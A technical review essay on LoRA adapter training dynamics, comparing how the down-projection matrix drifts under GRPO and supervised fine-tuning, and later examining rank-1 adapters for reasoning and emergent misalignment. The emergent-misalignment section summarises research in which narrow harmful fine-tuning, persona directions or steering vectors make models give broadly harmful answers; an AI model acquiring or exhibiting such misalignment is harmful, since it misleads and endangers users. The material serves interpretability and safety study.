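Liu and colleagues trained adapters for eight models. Four were base models (Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Qwen2.5 3B, and Llama-3.2 in its 3B and 1B sizes), and the other four were their instruction-tuned counterparts. The tasks were GSM8K, which has school-level word problems, and MATH, which has competition problems. Every linear layer in the transformer blocks had an adapter with rank 16 and alpha 32. The learning rates were 0.000005, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005.

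At each checkpoint they took the singular value decomposition of the weight change BA. Every row of BA is a linear combination of the rows of A, so if the columns of B are linearly independent, the right singular vectors span the row space of A. Likewise, if the rows of A are linearly independent, the left singular vectors span the column space of B. The right-subspace overlap between two checkpoints therefore measures how far A's row space has turned, and the left-subspace overlap does the same for B's column space. Neither overlap depends on which of the many equivalent pairs (B, A) the training produced.

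Both overlaps compare later checkpoints with step 5, because BA is zero at the start and has no direction. For A, using step 5 instead of the start matters only at high learning rates. The first five Adam steps can move an entry of A by about 3.3 times the learning rate. In most layers of Llama-3.2-3B, which have 3,072 inputs, that is 0.2 per cent of the entry's starting standard deviation at the lowest rate, 2 per cent at 0.00005, 16 per cent at 0.0005 and 160 per cent at 0.005. Step 5 is therefore a good substitute for A0 at the two lowest rates, but it is useless at the highest.

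The choice of baseline matters for B at every learning rate, because B is still tiny at step 5 and small updates can easily change its direction. The baseline also mattered in Ban and Ji's comparison with the second step.

The overlap also weights all 16 directions equally, so if training turned one of them completely and left the others unchanged, the overlap would fall by only 0.06.

### From supervised fine-tuning to GRPO

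GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in several ways at once. To find out which difference matters, Liu and colleagues trained the same models in four ways:

- SFT on the reference answers
- rejection sampling, which trains on the model's own correct answers
- rejection sampling with a baseline, which weights each answer by its score minus the mean score of all answers to the same prompt
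- GRPO, which also draws new answers as the model changes and limits how far each update can go

Both kinds of rejection sampling used the same stored answers. If two of eight answers to a prompt are correct, the version without a baseline gives the correct answers a weight of 1 and the wrong ones 0. The baseline lowers these weights to 0.75 and −0.25, so training also makes the wrong answers less likely.

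Under the usual initialisation, the left subspace (B's column space) generally turned more than the right subspace (A's row space) in RL, as it did in SFT. At small learning rates, the left subspace turned much faster under GRPO than under SFT, but the gap narrowed as the learning rate rose. Liu and colleagues plot these overlaps as curves without giving values, so we can tell which changes were larger but not exactly by how much. The patterns were the same on MATH and GSM8K.

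They then started A at zero and B at random. The right subspace turned more, and the gap between GRPO and SFT appeared there too. In both RL and SFT, the matrix that starts at zero turns most. This is good evidence that A's apparent stability in RL comes largely from its full-size random start, since A turned readily on the same tasks when it started at zero.

Rejection sampling behaved like SFT without a baseline and like GRPO with one. The same split appeared in the effective rank of BA, which can be at most 16 here. The table gives the trend in effective rank on GSM8K across the models, and the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from another set of runs, which lasted at most 1,000 steps with a learning rate that fell linearly to zero. The last two columns are calculated for a full 1,000 steps.

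| Learning rate | Effective rank, SFT | Effective rank, GRPO | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, GRPO | Cosine of A with A0, random signs | Cosine, always the same sign |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.000005 | falls | falls | 32.4 | 27.0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.00005 | rises after about step 25 | falls | 43.0 | 42.4 | 0.996 | 0.38 |
| 0.0005 | rises after about step 25 | falls | 42.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
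| 0.005 | falls | falls | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.11 | less than 0.01 |

The accuracy columns may matter more for A than the overlaps, because they show which learning rates work. SFT works well at 0.0005, where noise alone would move A far from its start. GRPO collapses at that rate, with all four models in the sweep scoring below 3 per cent on GSM8K. Each model did best at 0.00005 or 0.000005 on both tasks. At those rates, noise can't move A far from its start in 1,000 steps, though updates with consistent signs still could. Many runs also moved A less than the table allows, because training stopped once three consecutive checks, 50 steps apart, showed no improvement.

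The falling effective rank makes the overlap harder to interpret. As a few directions dominate BA, most of the 16 directions in the average have little effect on the adapter's output. The matrix A could therefore turn towards an important input feature in one dominant direction while the right-subspace overlap stayed high.

### Why subtracting the mean has this effect

The effect of the baseline follows from simple algebra. Let g_i be the gradient that would make answer i more likely, r_i its score and K the number of answers to a prompt. Split each gradient into the group's average s and a remainder c_i, so that g_i = s + c_i. Without a baseline, the update is

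(1/K) Σ r_i g_i = r̄ s + (1/K) Σ r_i c_i

where r̄ is the mean score. With a baseline, the weights r_i − r̄ add up to zero, so s drops out and the update is

(1/K) Σ (r_i − r̄) g_i = (1/K) Σ r_i c_i

The baseline removes exactly r̄ s, the part of the update shared by all answers to a prompt. In SFT, a comparable part recurs across batches and pushes the model towards the format and vocabulary of the reference answers. Without this shared part, successive RL updates point in less similar directions.

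This could make B turn faster while A drifts more slowly. B starts at zero, so it is the sum of its steps, and its direction changes whenever later steps point in a different direction from early ones. A is its random start plus a sum of steps, and that sum grows more slowly when the steps point in different directions. The claim about A is an inference, since Liu and colleagues emphasise the gap between GRPO and SFT only for B.

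The experiments also omit a useful case, an online run without a baseline. When a model trains on its own fresh samples, the average of g_i over all possible answers is zero, so subtracting a baseline mainly reduces noise. With stored answers, this average moves away from zero as the model changes, so subtracting a baseline also changes the expected update. The experiments therefore identify mean subtraction as the cause when the model trains on stored answers, but its effect could be smaller in online training.

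Liu and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a simplified model. The model learns by plain gradient descent from pairs of correlated inputs, which represent two answers to one prompt. In one example that satisfies their assumptions, subtracting the pair's mean keeps 20 per cent of the error energy in features that the two answers share and 70 per cent of the energy in features on which they differ. The benefit of a step grows in proportion to the learning rate, while the harm from noise grows with the square of that rate. Subtracting the mean lowers the best learning rate because it weakens the shared part of the error, which gives the most progress per unit of error. This would explain why GRPO collapsed at a rate that suited SFT.

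The theorem covers the rotation of B's column space and doesn't directly apply to A in a language model. In the simplified model, the data reach B first, whereas in an ordinary LoRA layer they reach A first. The theorem also assumes SGD instead of Adam.

In a final RL experiment, Liu and colleagues changed B's optimiser to encourage rotation and kept ordinary Adam for A. Llama-3.2-3B's mean GSM8K accuracy rose from 42.4 per cent (standard error 3.3 points) to 47.7 per cent (standard error 1.9 points). The new optimiser had the highest mean in six of eight combinations of model and task. If the gains are real, they did not require changing A's optimiser.

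### How far A can drift in a typical run

Published RL runs with LoRA often use learning rates even lower than 0.00005. Sawant (2026), in *When Gradient Importance Lies*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for 1,000 steps at 0.00001. *AFA-LoRA* (2025) used rates from 0.000013 for a 32-billion-parameter model to 0.00002 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

At a learning rate of 0.00001, init_A/LR_A is about 900 steps in a layer with 4,096 inputs. Over 1,000 steps, noise moves an entry by about 0.035 standard deviations, while steps that all have the same sign move it by about 1.1. The table converts such movements into cosines with A0, assuming the learning rate stays at 0.00001. In the middle case, 55 per cent of an entry's steps again go in one direction. The 8,192-step run is by Yin, Wu and colleagues and is discussed below. The last row uses the training length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known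 model trained with RL but without LoRA.

| Run | Inputs per layer | Random signs | 55 to 45 split | Always the same sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 steps (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 1,536 | 0.9998 | 0.997 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 steps | 4,096 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.67 |
| 8,192 steps (7-billion-parameter model) | 3,584 | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 10,400 steps | 4,096 | 0.994 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

In supervised training at a learning rate of 0.0002, 1,000 updates with random signs would leave a cosine similarity of 0.82 between A and its starting value, A0. If the signs split 55 to 45 instead, the similarity would be 0.40. Typical RL runs should preserve much more of A0 than this. That is less certain for a run of 10,000 steps, because a slight but persistent preference for one direction would by then have changed A substantially.

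At such low learning rates, the bfloat16 rounding described earlier can also keep A from changing. A step of 0.00001 is too small to change entries with magnitudes above about 0.004, which make up three quarters of A in a layer with 4,096 inputs.

Sawant measured smaller gradients for A than for B, averaged over the last 200 steps. Each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix, so this would be consistent with B still being small relative to A late in the run. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 1,000 steps in the same direction would bring an entry of B only to about 0.01, while A's entries start with a standard deviation of 0.015 in that model. The smaller gradient doesn't itself slow A's movement, because Adam rescales it.

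### Which side matches full fine-tuning

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, compared a LoRA adapter with the result of ordinary RL on all the weights. Earlier work had found that the strongest singular component of a full RL update, scaled up to the size of the whole update, preserves nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. That component has one output direction, u₁, and one input direction, v₁. Ye and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and measured the angle between B and u₁ and the angle between A and v₁. (They swap the usual letters and call the output side A.)

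The output angle was consistently smaller than the input angle across layers, so the up-projection came closer than the down-projection to the direction that full fine-tuning found. Ye and colleagues argue that RL mainly adjusts how the model selects its outputs, and that a layer's inputs are too varied and context-dependent for a single direction to capture.

A simpler explanation is that B started at zero and A didn't, if Ye and colleagues used the usual initialisation. B's direction then comes entirely from training, while the updates to A have to outweigh its random starting values to change its direction much. With 3,584 inputs, a random row makes an angle of about 89 degrees with any fixed direction, and Ye and colleagues don't compare their input angles with this value. A run with A starting at zero and B at random would distinguish the two explanations. When Liu and colleagues reversed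 the initialisation this way, the faster rotation moved to the input side, which suggests that the starting values explain at least part of the asymmetry.

The study compares A with v₁ rather than with its random start, A0, so it can't show how far A moved. A could have moved far towards some other useful direction. The study also describes its training data inconsistently. One passage describes the dataset as the one used for the full runs, which is identified elsewhere as a set of arithmetic puzzles. Another describes it as a subset of a large reasoning collection.

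Ye and colleagues also report that the overall similarity between the adapter and the top component was near zero. For rank-1 matrices, the ordinary cosine is the product of the cosines of the two angles, so a random A would bring it close to zero however well B matched u₁. But their printed formula instead takes the norm of the entry-by-entry product of the two matrices, which would be only about 0.001 even for two identical rank-1 matrices of this width with Gaussian factors. If the code follows the formula, the near-zero similarity is uninformative.

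### How much an adapter has to learn in RL

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL even at rank 1. The company trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH with a basic policy-gradient method that, like GRPO, subtracts each group's mean score. It tried a range of learning rates for each setting, and the best LoRA runs reached the same accuracy as the best full fine-tuning runs, within the noise of RL. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of rates. In larger runs with Qwen3-8B on the harder DeepMath dataset, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved almost identically. As the models learned to check their work and backtrack, their answers also lengthened in the same way.

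Thinking Machines had expected this from an argument about information. A policy-gradient update multiplies a gradient S, which depends on the sampled answer, by the advantage, a single number that depends on the answer's score. Given the training history, S contains no information about the scoring rule, so all such information has to come through the advantage. For a right-or-wrong score, that is roughly one bit per answer, whereas SFT can learn something from every token.

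The MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the runs provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results too.

By this count, B has enough capacity without A's parameters. At the earlier figure of 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.2 million bits, ten times what the MATH runs could supply.

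Even with enough capacity, B may not receive the input it needs. At rank 1, B receives one number per token in each adapted layer. If A is random, that number may barely reflect the feature the behaviour should depend on, and B can't recover that feature from that layer alone, whatever its capacity. Thinking Machines trained A along with B and doesn't report how far A moved, so the success at rank 1 could mean that random directions across many layers were good enough, or that training moved A towards better ones.

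The argument also doesn't limit how far A moves. S has one number for each adapter parameter, and each update adds some multiple of S to the weights. A could therefore end up containing a lot of information about the model's own sampled answers but very little about the scoring rule. If A moves away from its random start during RL, that doesn't necessarily mean the adapter has learned the task.

### Do higher ranks help?

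Other RL studies disagree about how much rank matters. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained five models with at most 1.5 billion parameters at ranks 8, 64 and 256, using GRPO on 7,000 reasoning problems. They limited each run to 24 hours on one GPU, or about 300 steps. Rank 8 learned little. At rank 256, the reward rose steadily for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been trained with RL. Two models with heavy earlier training in mathematics or reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, became unstable or collapsed at that rank.

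They also measured the change in entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. A large rise or fall means training altered the model's behaviour a lot.

| Rank | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | −13.7% | −2.0% | −5.5% | −6.7% | +37.7% |
| 64 | −67.9% | −11.0% | −62.1% | −2.7% | −3.8% |
| 256 | −92.5% | −61.5% | −60.1% | −27.0% | −31.7% |

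Khan and colleagues conclude that a low rank keeps the model close to where it started. In four of the five models (all but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), the change at rank 256 was at least four times the change at rank 8.

The learning rate could explain much of this. Khan and colleagues used the same learning rate and alpha for all runs, and they write the adapter as W + BA, with no multiplier. If their code also left BA unscaled, the first Adam updates to a layer would be 32 times larger at rank 256 than at rank 8. Raising the rank would then act like raising the learning rate, and the collapses would resemble those that Liu and colleagues saw when they raised the learning rate. If the code divided BA by the rank, the first updates would be equal in size and rank would be a better explanation. They also ran each configuration with only one random seed.

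The final scores raise another doubt. All nine competition scores for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are within 0.1 points of the untrained model's, which is odd because these models' entropy had fallen by more than half. DeepScaleR did improve, from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest.

The study didn't measure A. If the learning rate was 0.00001, then after 300 steps in the same direction, A would still have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its random start, A0, in a layer with 1,536 inputs, whatever the rank. Any benefit of rank 256 would then come mostly from giving B more random measurements of the input, not from a better-trained A.

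Higher rank didn't always help. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), which trained Qwen3 8B, LoRA scored 78.1 per cent at rank 8 and 76.2 at rank 16 on a hard subset of DeepMath, against 77.3 for full fine-tuning. LoRA did poorly at rank 256, and changing the number of answers per prompt didn't fix this. These are single runs, and full fine-tuning varied by about 7.6 points between seeds, so the differences between ranks are weak evidence about the effect of rank.

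Sawant kept the total rank fixed and gave higher ranks to layers with larger gradients. Accuracy on GSM8K was 70.0 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent when every layer had rank 32, although the training rewards were nearly the same. This seems to conflict with the idea that rank 1 is enough, but it comes from one seed and 200 test questions, and the confidence intervals overlap.

### RL with A frozen

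*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether RL needs a trained A. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for 1,024 steps on about 17,400 mathematics problems. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves more room for unlikely answers to become more likely. Every adapter had a learning rate of 0.00001, and the standard settings were rank 32 and alpha 64. One version, LoRA-FA, froze A at its random start.

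The table gives the paper's printed average and the simple mean of the six test accuracies in its results. The two differ, and the paper's table includes no explanation.

| Method | Printed average | Mean of six accuracies |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA with A frozen | 43.0 | 36.9 |
| LoRA+ | 43.9 | 38.0 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |

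Freezing A did not hurt performance by either measure. The drift calculation predicts this, since random-sign steps at this rate would leave A's cosine with A0 at 0.9998, making the two versions almost the same adapter. But by the simple mean, ordinary LoRA showed no improvement in this run. If training brought no improvement, the comparison can't show that a random A is good enough. Results on individual tests were mixed, with the frozen version scoring 4 points lower on the 2024 AIME and 1.4 points higher on MATH-500.

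VeRA, which freezes both matrices at random values and trains only scaling factors, did worse than freezing A alone. It seems that RL needs at least one trained matrix, and that training B is enough. Yin, Wu and colleagues conclude that RL tolerates freezing half of an adapter but not more extreme cuts in trainable parameters, including rank-1 adapters. Their conclusion about rank-1 adapters contradicts Thinking Machines. The disagreement may come from tuning, since Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate at each setting, while Yin, Wu and colleagues used one rate throughout their main comparison.

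The single learning rate also complicates their finding that initialisations built from the pretrained weights fail in RL. PiSSA averaged 0.2 per cent, and MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest singular directions instead of the strongest, averaged 18.0. Yin, Wu and colleagues argue that RL changes the pretrained weights outside their main directions, so starting in those directions works against it. But Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA can need about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate even in SFT. The collapse shows that a random A is safer at LoRA's usual settings, but it may not be safer at others.

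In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) compared freezing A with freezing B in supervised training. They set the frozen matrix to singular directions of the pretrained weights and chose the learning rate separately for each version. On a task that required a fixed output format, accuracy at rank 2 was 77 to 78 per cent with A frozen, 58 to 65 per cent with B frozen and 80 per cent for ordinary LoRA of about the same size as the frozen-B version. Freezing A still did better than freezing B when the frozen A was random. The advantage narrowed above rank 8 on most combinations of task and model, so it may not hold at rank 32, which Yin, Wu and colleagues used. Any difference between SFT and RL could also affect it.

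## Do rank-1 adapters for misalignment and reasoning have a meaningful down-projection?

Rank-1 adapters for misalignment and reasoning may have a meaningful down-projection A, but the published evidence doesn't separate a learned A from its random start, A0. In one reasoning model, many of the A vectors respond to recognisable features of the text, but random vectors might respond to some of the same features. Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Several experiments suggest that adding one fixed vector is often enough to produce it, which would leave A with little role in selecting inputs. The cosines with A0 below are again calculations that assume Adam and the default uniform start.

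### One number per token

At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column, so the adapter adds

alpha × (A·x) × B

to the layer's output. A·x is one number. Its size determines how strongly the adapter adds B's vector at each token, and its sign determines whether the adapter adds or subtracts it. The standard and rank-stabilised scaling rules agree here, because r and √r are both 1.

Rank 1 is the clearest test of whether A has learned, because B can't make up for a poor direction by combining several random measurements. Rank 1 also removes most of the factorisation ambiguity, since it fixes the directions of A and B up to scale and sign, as *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper adds that A is still not easy to interpret, because a single direction has to serve the whole fine-tuning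 task and will respond to several unrelated things.

Let μ be the layer's average input. The adapter's number then has two parts:

A·x = A·μ + A·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token, so on its own it would turn the adapter into a constant steering vector, a fixed vector added to a layer's output to change the model's behaviour. The second part varies with the input and lets the adapter act more strongly on some tokens than on others. A can learn by turning towards μ, which only strengthens the constant steering effect, or by turning towards a direction that separates some inputs from others, which makes A a detector.

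### The emergent-misalignment adapters

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) produced a minimal version of emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter and linked its onset to a sudden rotation of B. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) found similar misalignment directions in the activations of models fine-tuned on different data. Both findings concern what the adapter adds to the model, which depends mainly on B, rather than which inputs A responds to.

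In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Alpha was 256, the learning rate was 0.00002, and each phase lasted roughly 700 steps.

The learning rate is a tenth of the 0.0002 used in most of the earlier examples, and the multiplier of 256 is far above the usual 1 or 2. By the calculations for rank and alpha, this combination should keep A close to A0. The result also depends on which matrix the adapter modifies. The ratio init_A/LR_A is about 245 steps for the last matrix of a feed-forward block, which has 13,824 inputs in this model and is a common choice for these adapters. It is about 400 steps for a matrix with 5,120 inputs. The table gives the cosine between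 A and A0 after 700 steps.

| Inputs and learning rate | Random signs | 55 to 45 split | Always the same sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13,824 inputs, constant rate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 13,824 inputs, rate falling linearly to zero | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 5,120 inputs, constant rate | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Unless the gradients pushed A the same way for most of the run, A probably kept most of its random start. Rao and colleagues didn't compare A with A0. They followed the paths of A and B during training instead, with a measure from the original experiment. For a vector v at step t, it is the cosine between

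v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t)

The score ranges from −1 for a vector that moves in a straight line to +1 for one that turns back on itself. The formula uses only differences between checkpoints, so A0 cancels out. The measure can reveal a turn in A's path that the ordinary cosine with A0 would not show.

It needs a baseline, though, because Adam's momentum makes even noise look fairly straight. With the usual momentum setting, pure noise would score about −0.7 rather than 0, so that score isn't evidence that the data are pulling the vector in a consistent direction.

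Rao and colleagues saw a spike at about step 200 of the first risky phase and none in the two later phases. But the model's behaviour also changed abruptly in the second phase. In their first version of the experiment, it largely stopped giving misaligned answers after 40 safe examples, or about five steps. Much of this apparent speed came from the safe answers being longer, and it largely disappeared when the lengths matched. If the analysis treated each phase separately, it would have missed a turn at the boundary. Still, they conclude that the rotation doesn't consistently accompany misalignment. Masiak and colleagues also cite Isayama and colleagues (2026), who saw B rotate during training on harmless data. The rotation is therefore a poor sign of misalignment, and it doesn't show what A responds to.

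### Does misalignment need a selective A?

An adapter trained on harmful medical advice could learn to make the model give harmful advice only about medicine, which requires either A or a later layer of the model to recognise medical questions. It could also push the model towards harmful answers on every topic, which requires only the constant part of A·x.

Training seems to favour the second solution. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment reached a lower loss than narrow misalignment and was more robust to perturbations. The model can still learn the narrow solution if training includes a KL-divergence loss, which penalises changes in its output probabilities. An A vector from that narrow training could help test whether A does the selecting. If it does, A·x should differ more between medical and other questions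 after narrow training than after ordinary training.

Fixed vectors can also cause some misalignment without an adapter. Drake and Eberstadt (2026, *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*) computed a "persona direction" for Qwen2.5 models as the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. When they added it to a model that shared only pretraining with the source model, 2.8 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same effect with fixed vectors taken from narrow fine-tuning.

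But a constant push is only part of the explanation. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from a model trained on openly harmful data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 21 to 10 per cent, so about half of the effect didn't depend on that direction. Steering a model towards the direction during training also failed to install the behaviour.

They also compared ranks on Qwen2.5-32B, using code with hidden security flaws as training data. Models trained with low-rank adapters gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time, against 0.3 per cent for full fine-tuning. The average change in activations had a cosine of +0.17 with the persona direction at rank 1 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. The rank-1 adapter therefore pushed the model towards the misaligned persona. But averaging over prompts hides most of the variation that a selective A would produce, so the cosine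 can't show whether A was selective.

### Adapters that add nearly the same vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case for an unselective A. In out-of-context reasoning, a model answers a new kind of question using information scattered across its fine-tuning data. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on several such tasks. In one, the model learned to pick risky options and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned the distances from a code-named city to other cities and then had to identify the city.

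They put a rank-64 adapter with alpha 32 on the last matrix of one feed-forward block and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about a naval campaign. Nearly all pairs of vectors had an absolute cosine close to 1, so the adapter was adding vectors along a single line.

This test would be uninformative at rank 1, because every added vector is a multiple of B and the absolute cosine is therefore 1 whatever A contains. The result is informative at rank 64, but the absolute cosine ignores the vectors' lengths and signs. The adapter could still have added a vector ten times as long at one token as at another, or pushed the model in opposite directions at the two tokens.

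Wang and colleagues therefore also tested fixed vectors. They extracted an average vector from the adapter and added the same amount of it each time. On a task about identifying numerical functions, this worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, though less reliably and with weaker generalisation. Fixed vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on all tasks without a trigger.

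Each of these vectors was constant, but the researchers sometimes added it only at certain tokens. For the cities and functions, these were the tokens of the code name, and for the risk tasks, the last token before the answer. By choosing these tokens, they did some of the selecting that an adapter would have to do through A. On the risk task with a trigger, a vector added at a fixed position still produced behaviour that depended on the trigger, probably because attention elsewhere in the model detected the trigger.

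Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, ran a much larger test of how constant an adapter's output is across inputs, using rank-8 adapters on every linear layer of 18 language models. They split each adapter's output as A·x was split above, into ΔWμ and ΔW(x − μ), where ΔW is the weight change. The constant part, ΔWμ, made up 89 per cent of the output's squared size. They then ran the models with only one of the two parts at a time. The table gives the share of the adapter's improvement that remained.

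| What the adapter learned | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits, such as answering in a given language | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations, such as returning the last word | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary mappings, such as a letter cipher | 74% | 26% |

On the 17 tasks, the two percentages add up to well over 100, so the parts were partly interchangeable. Two other ways of removing the constant part left 84 and 75 per cent of the improvement. The input-dependent part can therefore contribute to the improvement even when the model doesn't need it. The constant part did worst on the arbitrary mappings, where the model couldn't have known the rule before fine-tuning.

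### Constancy doesn't require a trained A

Gröger and colleagues also gave the models adapters with random weights. For each input, they measured the cosine between the change in the model's activations and the average change. On the 17 tasks, the cosine averaged 0.84 with random adapters and 0.91 with trained ones. On the behaviours in the other rows of the table, it averaged 0.66 with random adapters and 0.84 with trained ones. Much of the similarity in the changes across inputs therefore comes from the model itself, whose activations have a lot in common across inputs.

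Training did determine the direction of the change an adapter makes. The average change from a trained adapter had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with a fixed vector trained separately on the same task, compared with 0.06 for a random adapter. But the random adapters had a random B as well as a random A, and B determines which directions an adapter can write to, so B alone could explain the whole difference.

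With a random A, an adapter can produce a nearly constant vector more easily at high rank than at rank 1. Suppose the average input μ accounts for 80 per cent of the inputs' squared size, and the rest is spread evenly over very many directions. At rank 64, B can combine the 64 random measurements so that the constant part is about 16 times as large as the typical variation. At rank 1, the constant part is typically only 1.3 times as large, and in 38 per cent of random draws it is smaller than the variation. The nearly constant vectors that Wang and colleagues found at rank 64 are therefore compatible with an untrained A, but to produce such vectors at rank 1, an adapter would need either a favourable random A or some training of A.

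It wouldn't need much training. With 13,824 inputs, moving A towards μ by 2 per cent of its length would add a constant part nearly five times as large as the typical variation. At the learning rate used by Rao and colleagues, that takes about six steps in a consistent direction and leaves a cosine of 0.9998 with A0. As in the earlier example, A would look untouched even though its small movement had a large effect. But here A would have learned to respond to every input, which does little to show what triggers the behaviour.

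One could check this by freezing A at A0 and training only B, from many random seeds. If the task needs only a constant offset, the frozen adapters should do worst when A0·μ is close to zero, because B must then grow much larger to produce the same offset. If training A removes this dependence on the seed, it may be doing no more than rotating A towards μ.

### The reasoning adapter

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) looked directly at what A responds to. They trained rank-1 adapters for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct for five epochs on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each of the 64 layers had seven adapters, three in the feed-forward block and four in the attention block, for a total of 448.

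| Test | Before training | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapters achieved 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. They are a good place to look for learned A vectors because the task is demanding and each adapter has only one input direction. But 448 random directions could also have been good enough together, as with the rank-1 adapters that Thinking Machines trained by reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues don't give a learning rate, so one can't estimate how far A drifted.

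They treated each A vector as a probe, a direction whose dot product with the model's activations indicates whether some feature is present. For every adapter, they recorded this dot product at each token of the training data and collected the 64 contexts where it was strongest. One language model described what these contexts had in common and judged whether the description was specific and fitted all the examples. Another helped sort the descriptions into categories.

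Some adapters had clear themes. One responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents in mathematics, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The researchers say they picked these examples for their clarity. The judge rated 22 per cent of all the adapters as cleanly "monosemantic", meaning that they responded to one specific thing.

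For comparison, they ran the same procedure on the first 60 neurons of each feed-forward block in the original model. About the same share of neurons as adapters was monosemantic. The adapters responded more often than the neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases typical of reasoning.

The neurons are a useful reference for how interpretable a unit in this model usually is. Comparing the adapters with neurons on the same text also rules out that the adapters favoured these categories only because the text was about mathematics. But the comparison can't show that training shaped A, because most of the adapters read the activations that pass between blocks, whereas the neurons are inside the feed-forward blocks. A random direction in the activations that the adapters read might favour the same categories.

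Ward and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It took the 448 numbers at each token and produced about 2,000 usable features, 62 per cent of them cleanly monosemantic. This doesn't settle the question about A either. If only a few of the model's features are active at a time, 448 random measurements can preserve much of the information about them, so the autoencoder could recover features that no single A vector had learned.

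Experiments on the model's outputs were also inconclusive about A. Switching off all the feed-forward adapters badly damaged performance, and switching off the attention adapters did less harm, but both tests removed A and B together. Using the adapters' directions as steering vectors took more than 50 times the normal strength to produce a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack repeatedly.

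### Running the same interpretation on A0

A random vector can look interpretable because some tokens have unusual activations. Suppose the average input at the word "Wait" differs from the overall average by as much as a typical input does. If the variation is spread over many directions, a random A separates "Wait" from the other tokens by a number of standard deviations of A·x that follows a standard normal distribution. Among 448 random vectors, about 20 would separate it by at least two standard deviations in either direction. That could make "Wait" common among their strongest activations. Many other tokens have the same chance to stand out.

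Unusually large input vectors add to the problem, since nearly any direction responds strongly to them. Wang and colleagues ignored the earliest tokens of each passage because the vectors added there were sometimes unusually long. A procedure that uses only the strongest activations could repeatedly select such tokens and give them a tidy description.

Ward and colleagues don't report running the whole interpretation procedure on A0 as a control. This control should keep the text and the trained model the same and change only the probe vector, from A to A0, so that both probes are applied to identical activations. Gröger and colleagues used random adapters for a similar purpose, but they tested whether inputs moved in a common direction and didn't interpret what A responded to.

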